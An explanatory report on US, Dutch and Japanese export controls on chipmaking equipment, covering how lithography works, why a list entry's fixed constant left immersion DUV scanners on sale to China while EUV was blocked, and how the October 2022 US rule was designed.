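# Export controls on chipmaking equipment and the gap for older lithography machines

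## What do chipmaking machines do, and how does an export control reach them?

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require companies to obtain a government licence before selling the machines that make computer chips to certain countries or buyers. The most important of these machines is the lithography scanner, which projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon disc. China has been unable to buy the most advanced kind, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, since 2019. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports no deliveries since then. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict many other tools, and the Netherlands and Japan followed. The generation before EUV, the immersion scanner, stayed on sale to many Chinese buyers, although the better models now need a Dutch licence. Chinese chipmakers use immersion scanners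 to make chips that the three governments had hoped to stop them from making.

How much that gap matters, and whether anyone could close it, depends on what the machines can do and which of them a given law covers.

### How a fab builds a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the wiring between them. Apple's A16 phone processor has 16 billion transistors. A chip factory, or fab, makes many chips at once on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. It then saws the chips apart.

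The fab builds a chip in layers, from the transistors up through the wiring, and repeats roughly the same cycle for each one. First, a deposition machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with light-sensitive photoresist. The wafer then goes into the scanner, which shines light through a reticle, a plate carrying the pattern for that layer, and uses optics to shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. The light changes the resist chemically. In the type most fabs use, the exposed parts become easier to dissolve (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*), so baking and developing the resist removes them and leaves a stencil. An etching machine then uses reactive gases or a chemical bath to remove the film wherever the stencil is open. For some layers, the fab also fires ions into the silicon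 to adjust how well it conducts. Then it strips off the leftover resist, cleans the wafer and starts again with the next film.

Wafers are inspected throughout the cycle. Optical instruments measure whether each new pattern lines up with the one below, and electron-beam instruments, which are slower but have much higher resolution, check for individual defects. Software uses the measurements to correct the scanner for each exposure. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch scanner maker's annual report for 2025, also gives a reason lithography gets more attention than the other steps: it is the only one that processes each chip on the wafer individually.

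A 7 nm processor passes through lithography more than 80 times, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take six months. Errors accumulate along the way, so fabs closely watch their yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Most of the lithography passes do not need the fab's best scanner, so a leading-edge fab uses EUV for the most intricate layers and older machines for the rest.

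### Who makes the machines

Seven companies in three countries matter most for this story.

| Company | Headquarters | What it sells for the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography scanners, including all EUV scanners; some measurement and inspection |
| Nikon | Japan | Lithography scanners, including immersion |
| Canon | Japan | Lithography machines, mostly for older chip generations |
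| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating and developing, deposition, etching, cleaning |
| Applied Materials | United States | Tools for most steps, but no lithography or resist coating |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Measurement and inspection |

The market is very concentrated. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, draws on sales data the committee collected from the five largest of these firms (all but Nikon and Canon) and puts their combined share of world equipment sales at 80 to 85%. ASML alone has about 83% of the lithography market. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, the whole equipment market totaled $136.2 billion that year. ASML led with $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron and KLA.

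Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 9.6% of what fabs in China bought, Gregory Allen calculated in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024). The research firm Bernstein put their share of sales to fabs in China nearer 15%. Allen found that the Chinese tools were used almost entirely to make older kinds of chip. Chinese toolmakers have gained market share since, partly because foreign suppliers have pulled back from the Chinese market, as TechInsights notes.

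### What limits a scanner

When light passes through the fine openings of a reticle it spreads out, and the finer the pattern, the wider the spread. The scanner's optics have to gather enough of that spread light to rebuild the pattern on the wafer. If the pattern is too fine, the light that carries its detail misses the lens altogether and the lines blur into grey. One formula, the Rayleigh criterion, expresses the limit:

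$$\text{smallest half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern. If lines and gaps are equally wide, the half-pitch is the width of one line. The wavelength of the light is λ. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can take in. It equals the sine of the cone's half-angle multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. The remaining factor, k₁, covers the rest of the process, including the resist, the shape of the illumination, and deliberate distortions of the reticle that cancel out optical errors. Engineers can lower k₁, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. An image of parallel lines needs at least two of the spread beams to meet on the wafer. The widest angle a lens can accept between two beams gives a pitch of λ/(2NA), so the smallest half-pitch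 is 0.25 λ/NA.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 248 or 193 nm. A dry DUV scanner has only air between the lens and the wafer. Its numerical aperture is the refractive index of air, about 1, times the sine of the largest angle at which light reaches the wafer, so it must stay below 1. Even a perfect dry scanner at 193 nm therefore could not print a half-pitch under 48 nm. An immersion scanner raises the aperture limit by placing a thin layer of water under the lens, because water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives 1.35 as the numerical aperture of the company's best immersion optics.

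For an immersion scanner, the formula gives 193 / 1.35, or 143 nm, times k₁. With a k₁ of 0.28, which is tight but workable in a factory, the result is 40 nm. For a standard EUV scanner, the formula gives 13.5 / 0.33, or 41 nm, times k₁. With a more relaxed k₁ of 0.32, the result is 13 nm.

| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Floor at k₁ = 0.25 | Working half-pitch | k₁ this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
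| Dry DUV (best 193 nm model) | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | 65 nm | 0.31 |
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | about 40 nm | 0.28 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

The last column shows that EUV works further from its physical limit than immersion does, even though it prints lines a third as wide. Immersion is already close to its limit. ASML reached an aperture of 1.35 in 2007 with a scanner that could print 36.5 nm, according to *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007). Those figures give a k₁ of 0.255. The company's best DUV optics have the same aperture today. To print finer lines with an immersion scanner, a fab has to build a single layer out of several exposures or extra process steps, a technique called multi-patterning.

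EUV gets around the limit by using light with a shorter wavelength, 13.5 nm. Almost every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 layers of carefully chosen materials. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. ASML reports in *EUV lithography systems* that the technology took more than €6 billion of research over 17 years. The American Enterprise Institute report puts the price of one machine at $150 million to $400 million. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. It also makes about 90% of immersion scanner shipments, and Nikon is the other established supplier.

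### Overlay and node

Overlay is the accuracy with which one printed pattern lines up with another. It is measured in nanometres, and a smaller number is better. If two layers are misaligned by several nanometres, a wire can miss enough of a 20 nm wide contact to ruin the chip. Multi-patterning requires tighter overlay because the separate exposures that form a single layer also have to line up with each other.

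The leading immersion scanners all share the same wavelength and aperture, so new ones differ from old ones in overlay and speed. The 2007 model had an overlay of 4.6 nm on a single machine and exposed 131 wafers an hour. A current mid-range model, the NXT:1980Fi, exposes between 275 and 330. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i*, the product page for the top of the range, advertises a 15% improvement in overlay over the previous model and does not mention finer lines.

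This is also why export rules for immersion scanners set their thresholds by overlay, specifically "dedicated chuck overlay". A chuck is the holder that clamps the wafer during exposure, and a modern scanner has two. Dedicated chuck overlay applies when a fab exposes every layer on the same chuck of the same machine, so it leaves out the mismatch between different chucks or machines. A fab that moves its wafers among a dozen scanners will usually see worse overlay.

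The industry names each generation of chips by its node, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. Decades ago this number matched a dimension that an engineer could measure on the chip, but it no longer does. According to ASML, chipmakers use EUV scanners with a resolution of 13 nm to make their 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes, so "3 nm" cannot be the width of a line that the scanner prints. The House Select Committee on the CCP treats node as a measure of size but acknowledges that it only "roughly approximates a chip's sophistication". A smaller node means more transistors in the same area and less power for the same computation. It does not identify the scanner that made the chip, which matters for export controls. A 7 nm chip, for example, can come from either an EUV or an immersion line.

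### Why control machines to limit AI chips

Developers train and run large AI models on large numbers of advanced processors. A government can limit another country's supply by restricting processor sales, as the United States does, but the other country can still make its own. Restricting sales of chipmaking machines makes that harder. The machines have few sellers, and the main ones are in three allied countries. The machines are also harder to smuggle than processors, which fit in a suitcase. They are large, need installation and maintenance, and sell in small numbers (ASML sold 535 of all kinds in 2025). A country that cannot buy a scanner faces years of work to build one. In an American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres call lithography an "optimal choke point" for these reasons, but they also count memory chips and packaging (the joining of processor and memory in one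 module) as bottlenecks in their own right, so scanners alone do not determine China's output. The toolmakers also depend on Chinese customers, who spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, or 39% of those companies' revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Restricting sales does not by itself affect machines that a fab already owns.

### What makes a sale need a licence

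An export control is usually a licence requirement. The seller applies to a government agency, which decides whether to grant the licence, and shipping without one is illegal. In the United States the agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and its rules are the Export Administration Regulations. Export controls differ in what triggers the licence requirement.

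A list-based control restricts products by their technical specifications. The government publishes the specifications, and any product that meets them needs an export licence, whoever the buyer is. For example, ASML needs a licence to ship an advanced immersion scanner outside the European Union, whether the customer is in Taiwan or Shanghai, but the Dutch government can approve the Taiwan application and refuse the Shanghai one. American lists can also single out destinations. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes list-based controls on semiconductor technology that apply to all Chinese entities. A restriction that covers every buyer in a country, regardless of who they are or what they make, is a countrywide control.

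Many chipmaking tools can make both old and new kinds of chips, and a list that covered them all would stop ordinary trade too. End-use controls instead apply according to what the buyer will do with the tool. For example, if an American etching tool is on no China-wide list, its maker can sell it without a licence to an unlisted Chinese fab that produces simple chips for cars. The maker needs a licence for the same machine if it knows the tool will go to a fab producing advanced chips. In late 2025 the clearest real case was the memory maker CXMT, which BIS had not put on any list of names but which fell under the end-use rules because it produced advanced memory. The weakness of these controls is that they depend on what the seller knows about a factory it does not run, and the buyer can move the tool later.

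The Entity List removes that guesswork by naming organisations. In December 2020 BIS added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, after which American suppliers needed licences to sell to it. But new companies aren't on the list until BIS adds them. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that SwaySure, PST and SiEn were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, but BIS didn't list them until December 2024.

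The effect of a licence requirement depends on how the agency reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason for an exception. For SMIC, BIS applied this presumption to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV equipment. CSIS describes this as effectively a prohibition on buying them. But very few tools are used only for the most advanced chips, so this wording left most equipment under a more permissive policy, and BIS went on to grant licences for equipment sales to SMIC.

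### How US law reaches a foreign machine

US export controls can apply to a scanner made in Veldhoven or an etching tool made in Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations cover US-origin items anywhere in the world and some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Those foreign-made goods can fall under the regulations in two ways.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to US export controls if the controlled American parts and software inside it exceed a set share of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* give thresholds of 25% and 0% for different goods and destinations. For example, a $10 million European tool containing $3 million of controlled American parts exceeds a 25% threshold, so the seller needs American permission for a sale to China that would require a licence if the tool were American. The same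 tool with $2 million of those parts would fall below the threshold. When the threshold is zero, one controlled part is enough. The part has to be essential to the machine, customarily included in its sale, and shipped with it. The lasers that ASML's California subsidiary Cymer makes for ASML's DUV scanners are the kind of component that meets this description when they come from the United States.

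When the Bureau of Industry and Security calculates the share of American content in a foreign product, it excludes the technology and source code that a company uses to design or produce the product. A machine that relies heavily on American know-how can therefore be counted as having little American content.

The foreign direct product rule covers that case. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) summarises it, a foreign-made item comes under US rules if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or the plant's major equipment, is such a product. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this to chipmaking equipment, with one version for certain advanced tools and another for sales to specially marked companies on the Entity List. The extension could cover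 a very large share of equipment, because every modern chipmaking tool contains chips and nearly all chips are made with some American technology. An etching tool assembled in Malaysia, with hardly any American parts by value, can need a US licence before it goes to one of the marked companies in China, just because of the chips in its control unit.

BIS's new rules do not apply to tools shipped from 33 exempt countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own equipment controls. A scanner shipped to China from ASML's plant in Veldhoven therefore falls under American law only if its US content brings it within other US rules. Otherwise, the Dutch government decides whether to allow the export.

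## Why was EUV kept from China when immersion DUV was not?

In 2019 ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship an EUV scanner to China, but not to ship an immersion scanner. The difference came from a list of sensitive goods that 41 governments had revised together in December 2014, more than three years before the United States began its campaign against the EUV sale. Once that campaign started, the Dutch government could block the EUV sale by not renewing a licence, an option it did not have for immersion scanners.

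### The list entry

The list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Russia. They meet every December, change the list only by consensus, and then write the changes into their own laws. Entry 3.B.1.f, numbered 3B001.f in American and EU law, covers lithography machines.

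The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1 of 20 October 2021* (2022) gives the entry as it stood in January 2022. A scanner was on the list if it met either of two conditions:

- its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nm; or
- it could produce a pattern with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less.

Exporters did not measure the feature size on a wafer. They calculated it, using the resolution formula with k₁ fixed at 0.35:

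$$\text{minimum resolvable feature size} = \frac{\lambda \times 0.35}{NA}$$

| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Shorter than 193 nm? | Calculated feature size | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV (best 193 nm model) | 193 nm | 0.93 | No | 73 nm | No |
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | No | 50 nm | No |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | Yes | 14 nm | Yes |

EUV scanners easily met both of the entry's conditions. Immersion scanners met neither, because their wavelength is 193 nm and the entry required a shorter one, and because their minimum feature size on paper was 50 nm, above the 45 nm limit. Yet fabs routinely use them to print lines of about 40 nm, which is within that limit.

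The entry left out every water-based immersion scanner, including any that could be built later. To bring the calculated size down to 45 nm, a scanner would need a numerical aperture of 193 × 0.35 / 45, or 1.50, but water under the lens limits the aperture to about 1.44. If the constant had been 0.31 instead of 0.35, the best immersion scanners would have come out at 44 nm and needed a licence.

Graphien (2023), an engineer writing under a pseudonym in *Litho World & Commerce*, treats the constant as a simple misunderstanding. Lithographers know the size of the pattern they have to print and calculate k₁ from it. The rule fixed k₁ and used it to calculate the size. Graphien says the result does not represent the real resolution of any system. The technical criticism is right, but Graphien blames the US Commerce Department for inserting the number in October 2022, although the EU text had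 the same number nine months earlier.

Immersion scanners had been on the control list before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) wrote the December 2014 changes to the list into American law and explained them. Until then the wavelength limit was 245 nm and the feature size limit was 95 nm, and the old entry covered every 193 nm scanner, dry or immersion. The members then lowered the limits to 193 nm and 45 nm. Both the old and new wavelength limits were at or just below a wavelength that fabs already used widely (248 nm in older DUV scanners, then 193 nm), so they did not cover machines at that wavelength.

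The Bureau of Industry and Security said the new limits were meant to "recognize the movement of the state of the art" in lithography and in chips of military significance. It added that the new feature size also required a new wavelength limit. Without one, 193 nm scanners would have stayed on the list because of their wavelength. In the same notice, the bureau relaxed its rules for some plasma etching machines on the ground that China already had equivalents, but it did not make that argument for scanners. It removed them because newer technology had overtaken them, which is the closest thing to an official reason for the line between EUV and immersion. The bureau did not mention the 0.35 constant, so it is unclear from this explanation whether the negotiators chose that number to keep immersion scanners off the list.

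American officials had reviewed applications for listed equipment case by case and approved most of them, according to CSET, so the 2015 change probably made only a limited difference to Chinese fabs. But taking equipment off the list removed the licence review at which a government could refuse a sale. By October 2020, EUV scanners were the only wafer scanners that needed an American licence for China under the list-based rules. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, and CSET attributes much of the increase to the shrinking list.

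### The licence that lapsed

The main account of the EUV decision is Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020 and based largely on unnamed officials. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV scanner, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. ASML has never named the buyer, but press reports identified it as SMIC.

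American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether its American content passed the 25% de minimis threshold, but one of Reuters' sources said it did not. The Trump administration then had to persuade the Dutch to block the sale, and held at least four rounds of talks with them. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts to discuss the security risks. During a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop it.

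ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. A renewal request would normally take eight weeks. On 18 July, during that period, Rutte visited the White House, where officials gave him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. The eight weeks passed without a new licence.

Formally, the Dutch government just never renewed the licence, although later accounts usually call this a ban. The foreign ministry said only that the government had sovereign discretion over such licences and would not discuss individual cases. ASML was still waiting for an answer in January 2020. More than a year later, van Gerven wrote in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that the request was officially still under review, with no date for a decision, and that most people assumed the government had shelved it for good.

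This let the Netherlands give Washington what it wanted without passing a new rule, naming China, or explaining itself in public. To restrict immersion scanners, the Dutch government would have had to act much more visibly, by either writing a national control for a product that the Wassenaar members had deliberately released or persuading all of them, including Russia, to put it back on the list.

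The Americans do not seem to have asked for a block on immersion DUV in 2019. Reuters describes a campaign against the sale of one EUV machine to one customer. It also reports that ASML expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 whether or not it got the licence for that machine, because it was still shipping older equipment.

### Why immersion stayed on sale

The 2015 notice explains why immersion scanners came off the list, but not why they stayed off after 2019, when U.S. officials were concerned enough about lithography to raise it with the Dutch prime minister. Writers have since suggested half a dozen reasons. The facts behind most of these are well documented, but writers have usually inferred from them what officials were thinking.

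Much of the chip industry routinely uses immersion scanners. A fab can make a 28 nm chip for a car or a television with the same kind of machine that SMIC used for 7 nm. The Diplomat (2022) called the technology critical for 28 nm production. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a CSET policy brief, estimates the cost of setting export controls at different thresholds. For each threshold, the table shows how much equipment of all kinds Chinese fabs would otherwise buy in 2021, and how expensive the best chips they could still make would be.

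| Chips the control would stop | Lithography used for them | Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 | Cost of remaining chips relative to 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Mostly immersion | $9.6 billion | 25 times |
| 28 nm and below | Immersion required | $7.5 billion | 13 times |
| 16 nm and below | Immersion or EUV | $1.1 billion | 5 times |
| 5 nm and below | EUV required | $0 | Less than twice |

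A control on EUV alone put no existing Chinese market at risk, because no fab in China was making 5 nm chips. For the same reason, it did not achieve much. Khan expected it to have a muted effect and considered it a fallback. A control on immersion DUV would have had a much larger effect, but it would have put billions of dollars of sales at risk each year.

Controlling scanners alone can't achieve the compromise in the 16 nm row, which appears to offer most of the security benefit for a small part of the cost. Khan argues that lithography suits export controls because each machine is specific to particular nodes. That is true of EUV but much less true of immersion, which fabs have used for everything from 45 nm to 7 nm. To block 16 nm chips but not 28 nm chips, a government has to restrict other tools or regulate what the buyer does with the scanner.

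China also owned many immersion scanners already. SMIC was using them at 40 nm, so Khan, an analyst who wanted controls, concluded that a 45 nm threshold would have a limited effect on China's access to such chips. He did not extend this argument to more advanced chips. China had little capacity at 28 nm and below in 2021, and he rated a control at that level "highly effective", at least in the near term. The installed base was therefore a reason to set the threshold below 45 nm, but a poor reason to keep selling new machines.

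According to *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), allied companies including TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel had fabs in China that made chips at 28 nm or below. A control covering every buyer in China would have affected these companies too unless it made exceptions, which both of these papers discuss.

It is harder to judge how much competition from Nikon influenced the decision. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, so the Dutch government could stop the supply alone. Nikon also makes immersion scanners, so if the Netherlands had restricted them and Japan had not, Nikon might have taken the Chinese market. A Dutch minister could reasonably have worried about this, but the published accounts of the 2019 decision do not show that it influenced the decision. Nikon was also a much smaller supplier and could not have replaced ASML quickly,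 and there was some evidence that Japanese firms would hold back. CSET recounts that after the United States put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, executives at several Japanese toolmakers told reporters that they would not sell to listed Chinese companies, partly to avoid angering the United States by taking business from American rivals.

ASML's revenue is easier to document. The company lost one EUV sale in 2019, and its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said that machines it could not ship to one country would go to customers in another. Khan and Flynn took that as a sign that controls would cost toolmakers little in the long run, because the world would need the same number of chips wherever they were made. That argument is weaker for immersion, because Chinese fabs were building capacity with heavy state subsidies and there was no guarantee that fabs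 elsewhere would buy as many scanners in their place. By 2024 ASML was earning nearly $12 billion a year in China, more than a third of its revenue, according to the American Enterprise Institute. That revenue explains why the Dutch might resist a ban now, but it explains less about 2019, since much of ASML's dependence on China developed after EUV was already being treated differently from immersion.

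The costs also fall unevenly. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, supports a full ban on immersion sales but acknowledges that companies such as ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would lose business, while American chipmakers and AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese competition. A Dutch official could reasonably ask why the Netherlands should accept losses that benefit American companies.

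### Did officials think multi-patterning would fail?

Many writers now assume that Washington didn't restrict immersion scanners because it didn't expect Chinese fabs to make advanced chips with them. Graphien gives the most specific version of this explanation. When the Americans were pressing the Dutch, TSMC had recently released the first 7 nm processors, made with immersion scanners and multi-patterning. A handful of critical layers needed three or four passes through the scanner, more than anyone had attempted before. EUV would need fewer. On this account, the Commerce Department assumed that only EUV could make 7 nm chips at production scale, and that without it China would stop at 10 nm.

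Specialists outside government did not share that assumption. Khan and Flynn wrote in April 2020 that fabs used immersion for chips down to 7 nm, and they expected the EUV ban to keep China only from going beyond 7 nm. TSMC had shown that immersion was sufficient by using it to make its own first 7 nm processors. If officials did believe that 7 nm was out of reach, they must have thought that a company without EUV would make the chips too slowly, and throw too many away, for production to be worth the cost.

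It was reasonable to assume that a commercial chipmaker would find it uneconomic to make advanced chips with immersion DUV. The American Enterprise Institute still thinks the economics would not be sound for TSMC or Samsung. But SMIC was never an ordinary commercial chipmaker. By Khan and Flynn's figures, state support between 2014 and 2018 was worth more than 40% of its revenue, against about 1 to 3% at TSMC, Intel and Samsung. A fab with that much support can keep running a process that loses money. Policymakers in Washington could have seen the SMIC figure in 2020.

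The belief is plausible, but any officials who held it had good reason to doubt it. It is uncertain whether any did, since Graphien does not quote an official or an internal document. The American Enterprise Institute observes that Chinese production has grown far faster than American policymakers had anticipated, which is consistent with their having held the belief, but it was writing in 2026, when the outcome was known.

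The need for allied consent is better supported by the evidence, at least for the later years. The United States does not make immersion scanners, and the EUV audit had shown that it had little direct power over a Dutch machine under the rules of the time. Ball (2025) told a House committee that American controls on American toolmakers were sound and that the real failure was not bringing allies into line, with immersion scanners perhaps the best example. Khan had warned in 2021 that the Netherlands might choose not to refuse licences. But consent cannot be the whole explanation, because an ally can only hold up a request that has been made, and the earliest American request about immersion scanners in these accounts dates from May 2022.

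In 2019, the reasons for treating EUV and immersion DUV differently were probably practical. EUV was new and already on the control list, and a Chinese company was about to receive a machine, so officials could use the export licence to stop a specific sale. Immersion scanners had been going to China for years, and restricting them would have required a much broader policy, which some people in Washington were already advocating.

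### The early proposals

Within months of the EUV decision, Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography equipment for features of 45 nm and below as a key constraint on China's chipmaking. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold this equipment, which included immersion scanners as well as EUV.

In April 2020, Khan and Flynn proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands deny China all lithography equipment capable of 45 nm or less, and called this the highest priority for new controls. They wrote in the main text that the three countries already controlled such equipment but typically granted licences. In an endnote they corrected this, explaining that the list's wording covered all EUV machines but missed "more advanced forms" of immersion equipment. "This loophole should be closed," they wrote. By the formula, the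 gap was wider than they said, because it let through every immersion scanner, not just the more advanced ones.

Khan and Flynn estimated that their controls would cut Chinese companies' share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if capacity is measured in transistors instead of wafers. The lower figures describe China after it has lost all its capacity at 45 nm and below. Stopping new sales would not cause that loss by itself, so Khan and Flynn had to assume that the machines already in China would wear out and that Chinese engineers could not keep them running without foreign help.

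Khan's 2021 brief was more careful about politics. It called for a presumption of denial on both EUV and immersion scanners, and offered three ways to go about controlling equipment:

- The Netherlands and Japan could control scanners alone. This was the simplest plan, because a fab that cannot buy a scanner has no reason to buy the tools that go with it.
- If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could lead controls on other equipment, such as advanced etching, ion implantation and inspection tools. These rules would be more complicated and would probably work for a shorter time, since Chinese toolmakers were closer to catching up there.
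- All three countries could control everything. The United States would then be giving up sales of its own, which might make the Dutch and Japanese more willing to give up theirs.

Khan also argued that either all the countries that make a tool should control its export or none should. Otherwise Chinese customers would switch suppliers, and the company whose government acted first would lose business for nothing. He doubted that the Wassenaar Arrangement could move fast enough and suggested a smaller group of chipmaking countries instead.

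The proposal gained official support in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, a group of experts advising the US government, recommended that the three countries presumptively deny licences for equipment capable of making chips at 16 nm and below, "particularly EUV equipment and ArF immersion lithography equipment", as van Gerven quotes it. (ArF, for argon fluoride, is the laser that produces the 193 nm light.) China was already not getting EUV equipment. Restricting immersion equipment at the 16 nm threshold was harder, because an immersion scanner that can make a 16 nm chip is also the one that a fab needs for 28 nm. Refusing it would have stopped new production of both.

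The EU entry of January 2022 still had the 45 nm limit and the 0.35 constant, so ASML could go on shipping immersion scanners to China without a licence. The Diplomat reported that Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, visited the Netherlands in late May 2022 and lobbied officials to stop those sales. The Dutch did not require licences for any immersion scanners until 2023.

In October 2022 the United States stopped waiting for a deal with the Netherlands and Japan and restricted its own companies' tool sales to China. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this a "major diplomatic gamble", because Dutch and Japanese firms could have taken the business that American firms gave up. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join the controls in late January 2023.

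## How was the October 2022 US rule designed?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) released the rule on 7 October, and the Federal Register published it on 13 October as 87 FR 62186. One half restricted sales of advanced processors and supercomputer parts to China. The other half was meant to stop China from making such chips itself. BIS listed certain tools that needed a licence for sale to any Chinese buyer, required a licence for anything going to a Chinese fab that made advanced chips, and limited what Americans could do for those fabs, even with foreign machines. It did not add immersion scanners to the list for China.

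In the rule's preamble, BIS said China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, to speed up military decisions, and to track its own citizens. BIS wanted to limit China's access to both the chips used for this computing and the equipment for making them. It acknowledged that the same equipment makes ordinary commercial chips, but argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made the two hard to separate.

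The White House had a broader aim, which was to keep "as large of a lead as possible", in the wording of GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 review by the audit office of Congress. In a September 2022 speech, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously kept to a "sliding scale", as CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* quotes him, meaning that it tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. BIS told the auditors that the speech previewed the October rule. The rule's thresholds reflect the new aim because they are fixed numbers. If the leading chipmakers keep advancing and the limit for China stays at 14 nm, the gap widens every year.

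### Entry 3B090: the deposition tools

The new list entry, 3B090, covered only deposition machines and described eleven kinds. Most of them make the metal contacts that connect transistors to the wiring, or the wiring itself, and one deposits the metal that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches on.

These jobs get harder as chips shrink. A contact starts as a narrow hole that the fab fills with metal. If the metal closes over the top before the bottom is full, it leaves a void, and the contact conducts badly or not at all. One of the eleven descriptions covers machines that can deposit tungsten or cobalt at under 500 °C, without leaving a void, in holes less than 40 nm wide and more than five times as deep as they are wide. BIS chose tools by what they could do at very small dimensions, so the entry did not cover most older deposition equipment.

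The entry controlled the tools it covered across all of China. Suppliers needed a licence to ship them to any Chinese fab, whether it was SMIC or a maker of simple chips for washing machines, and BIS applied a presumption of denial. BIS would instead judge applications case by case if the buyer had its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. The entry also covered specially designed parts, which BIS excluded from the usual licence exception for spares, so the rule affected machines that Chinese fabs had already installed.

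### The advanced-fab thresholds

The end-use control was much wider. It applied to any item under US export rules, from an etching machine to a pump, if the seller knew that it would go towards developing or making chips at a Chinese fab that produced any of the following:

- logic chips (such as processors) with non-planar transistors, or at a node of 16/14 nm or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
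- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

In a planar transistor, the current runs along the flat surface of the silicon. In the common non-planar design, it runs through a raised fin, which the transistor's gate can control from several sides. Chipmakers generally adopted fins at around 16/14 nm, so the first threshold's two tests, node size and transistor shape, overlap. If a fab gave its 14 nm process another name, the process would still be covered because its transistors are non-planar. NAND makers increase capacity by stacking cells in layers, which depends more on deposition and etching than on printing finer lines.

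The DRAM threshold has been easier to dispute. The Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly recalculated its chips' dimensions so that they fell outside the October 2022 limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The thresholds applied to the whole fab rather than to the particular tool or the chip it would make. If a fab ran one 14 nm line beside several older ones, a tool for the older lines needed a licence too. But a separate fab that made only 28 nm planar chips was not covered, even if the same company owned both. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* describes this as a difficult trade-off. China already made about 15% of the world's chips at 28 nm and above, by one estimate, and was investing heavily to make more.

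Because end-use controls depend on what the seller knows, they give sellers a reason not to ask what buyers make. BIS addressed this by requiring a licence if a seller of chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology knew the item would go into chip production in China but did not know whether the fab crossed the thresholds. BIS advised sellers to get a statement from the customer and check it against other information they could find.

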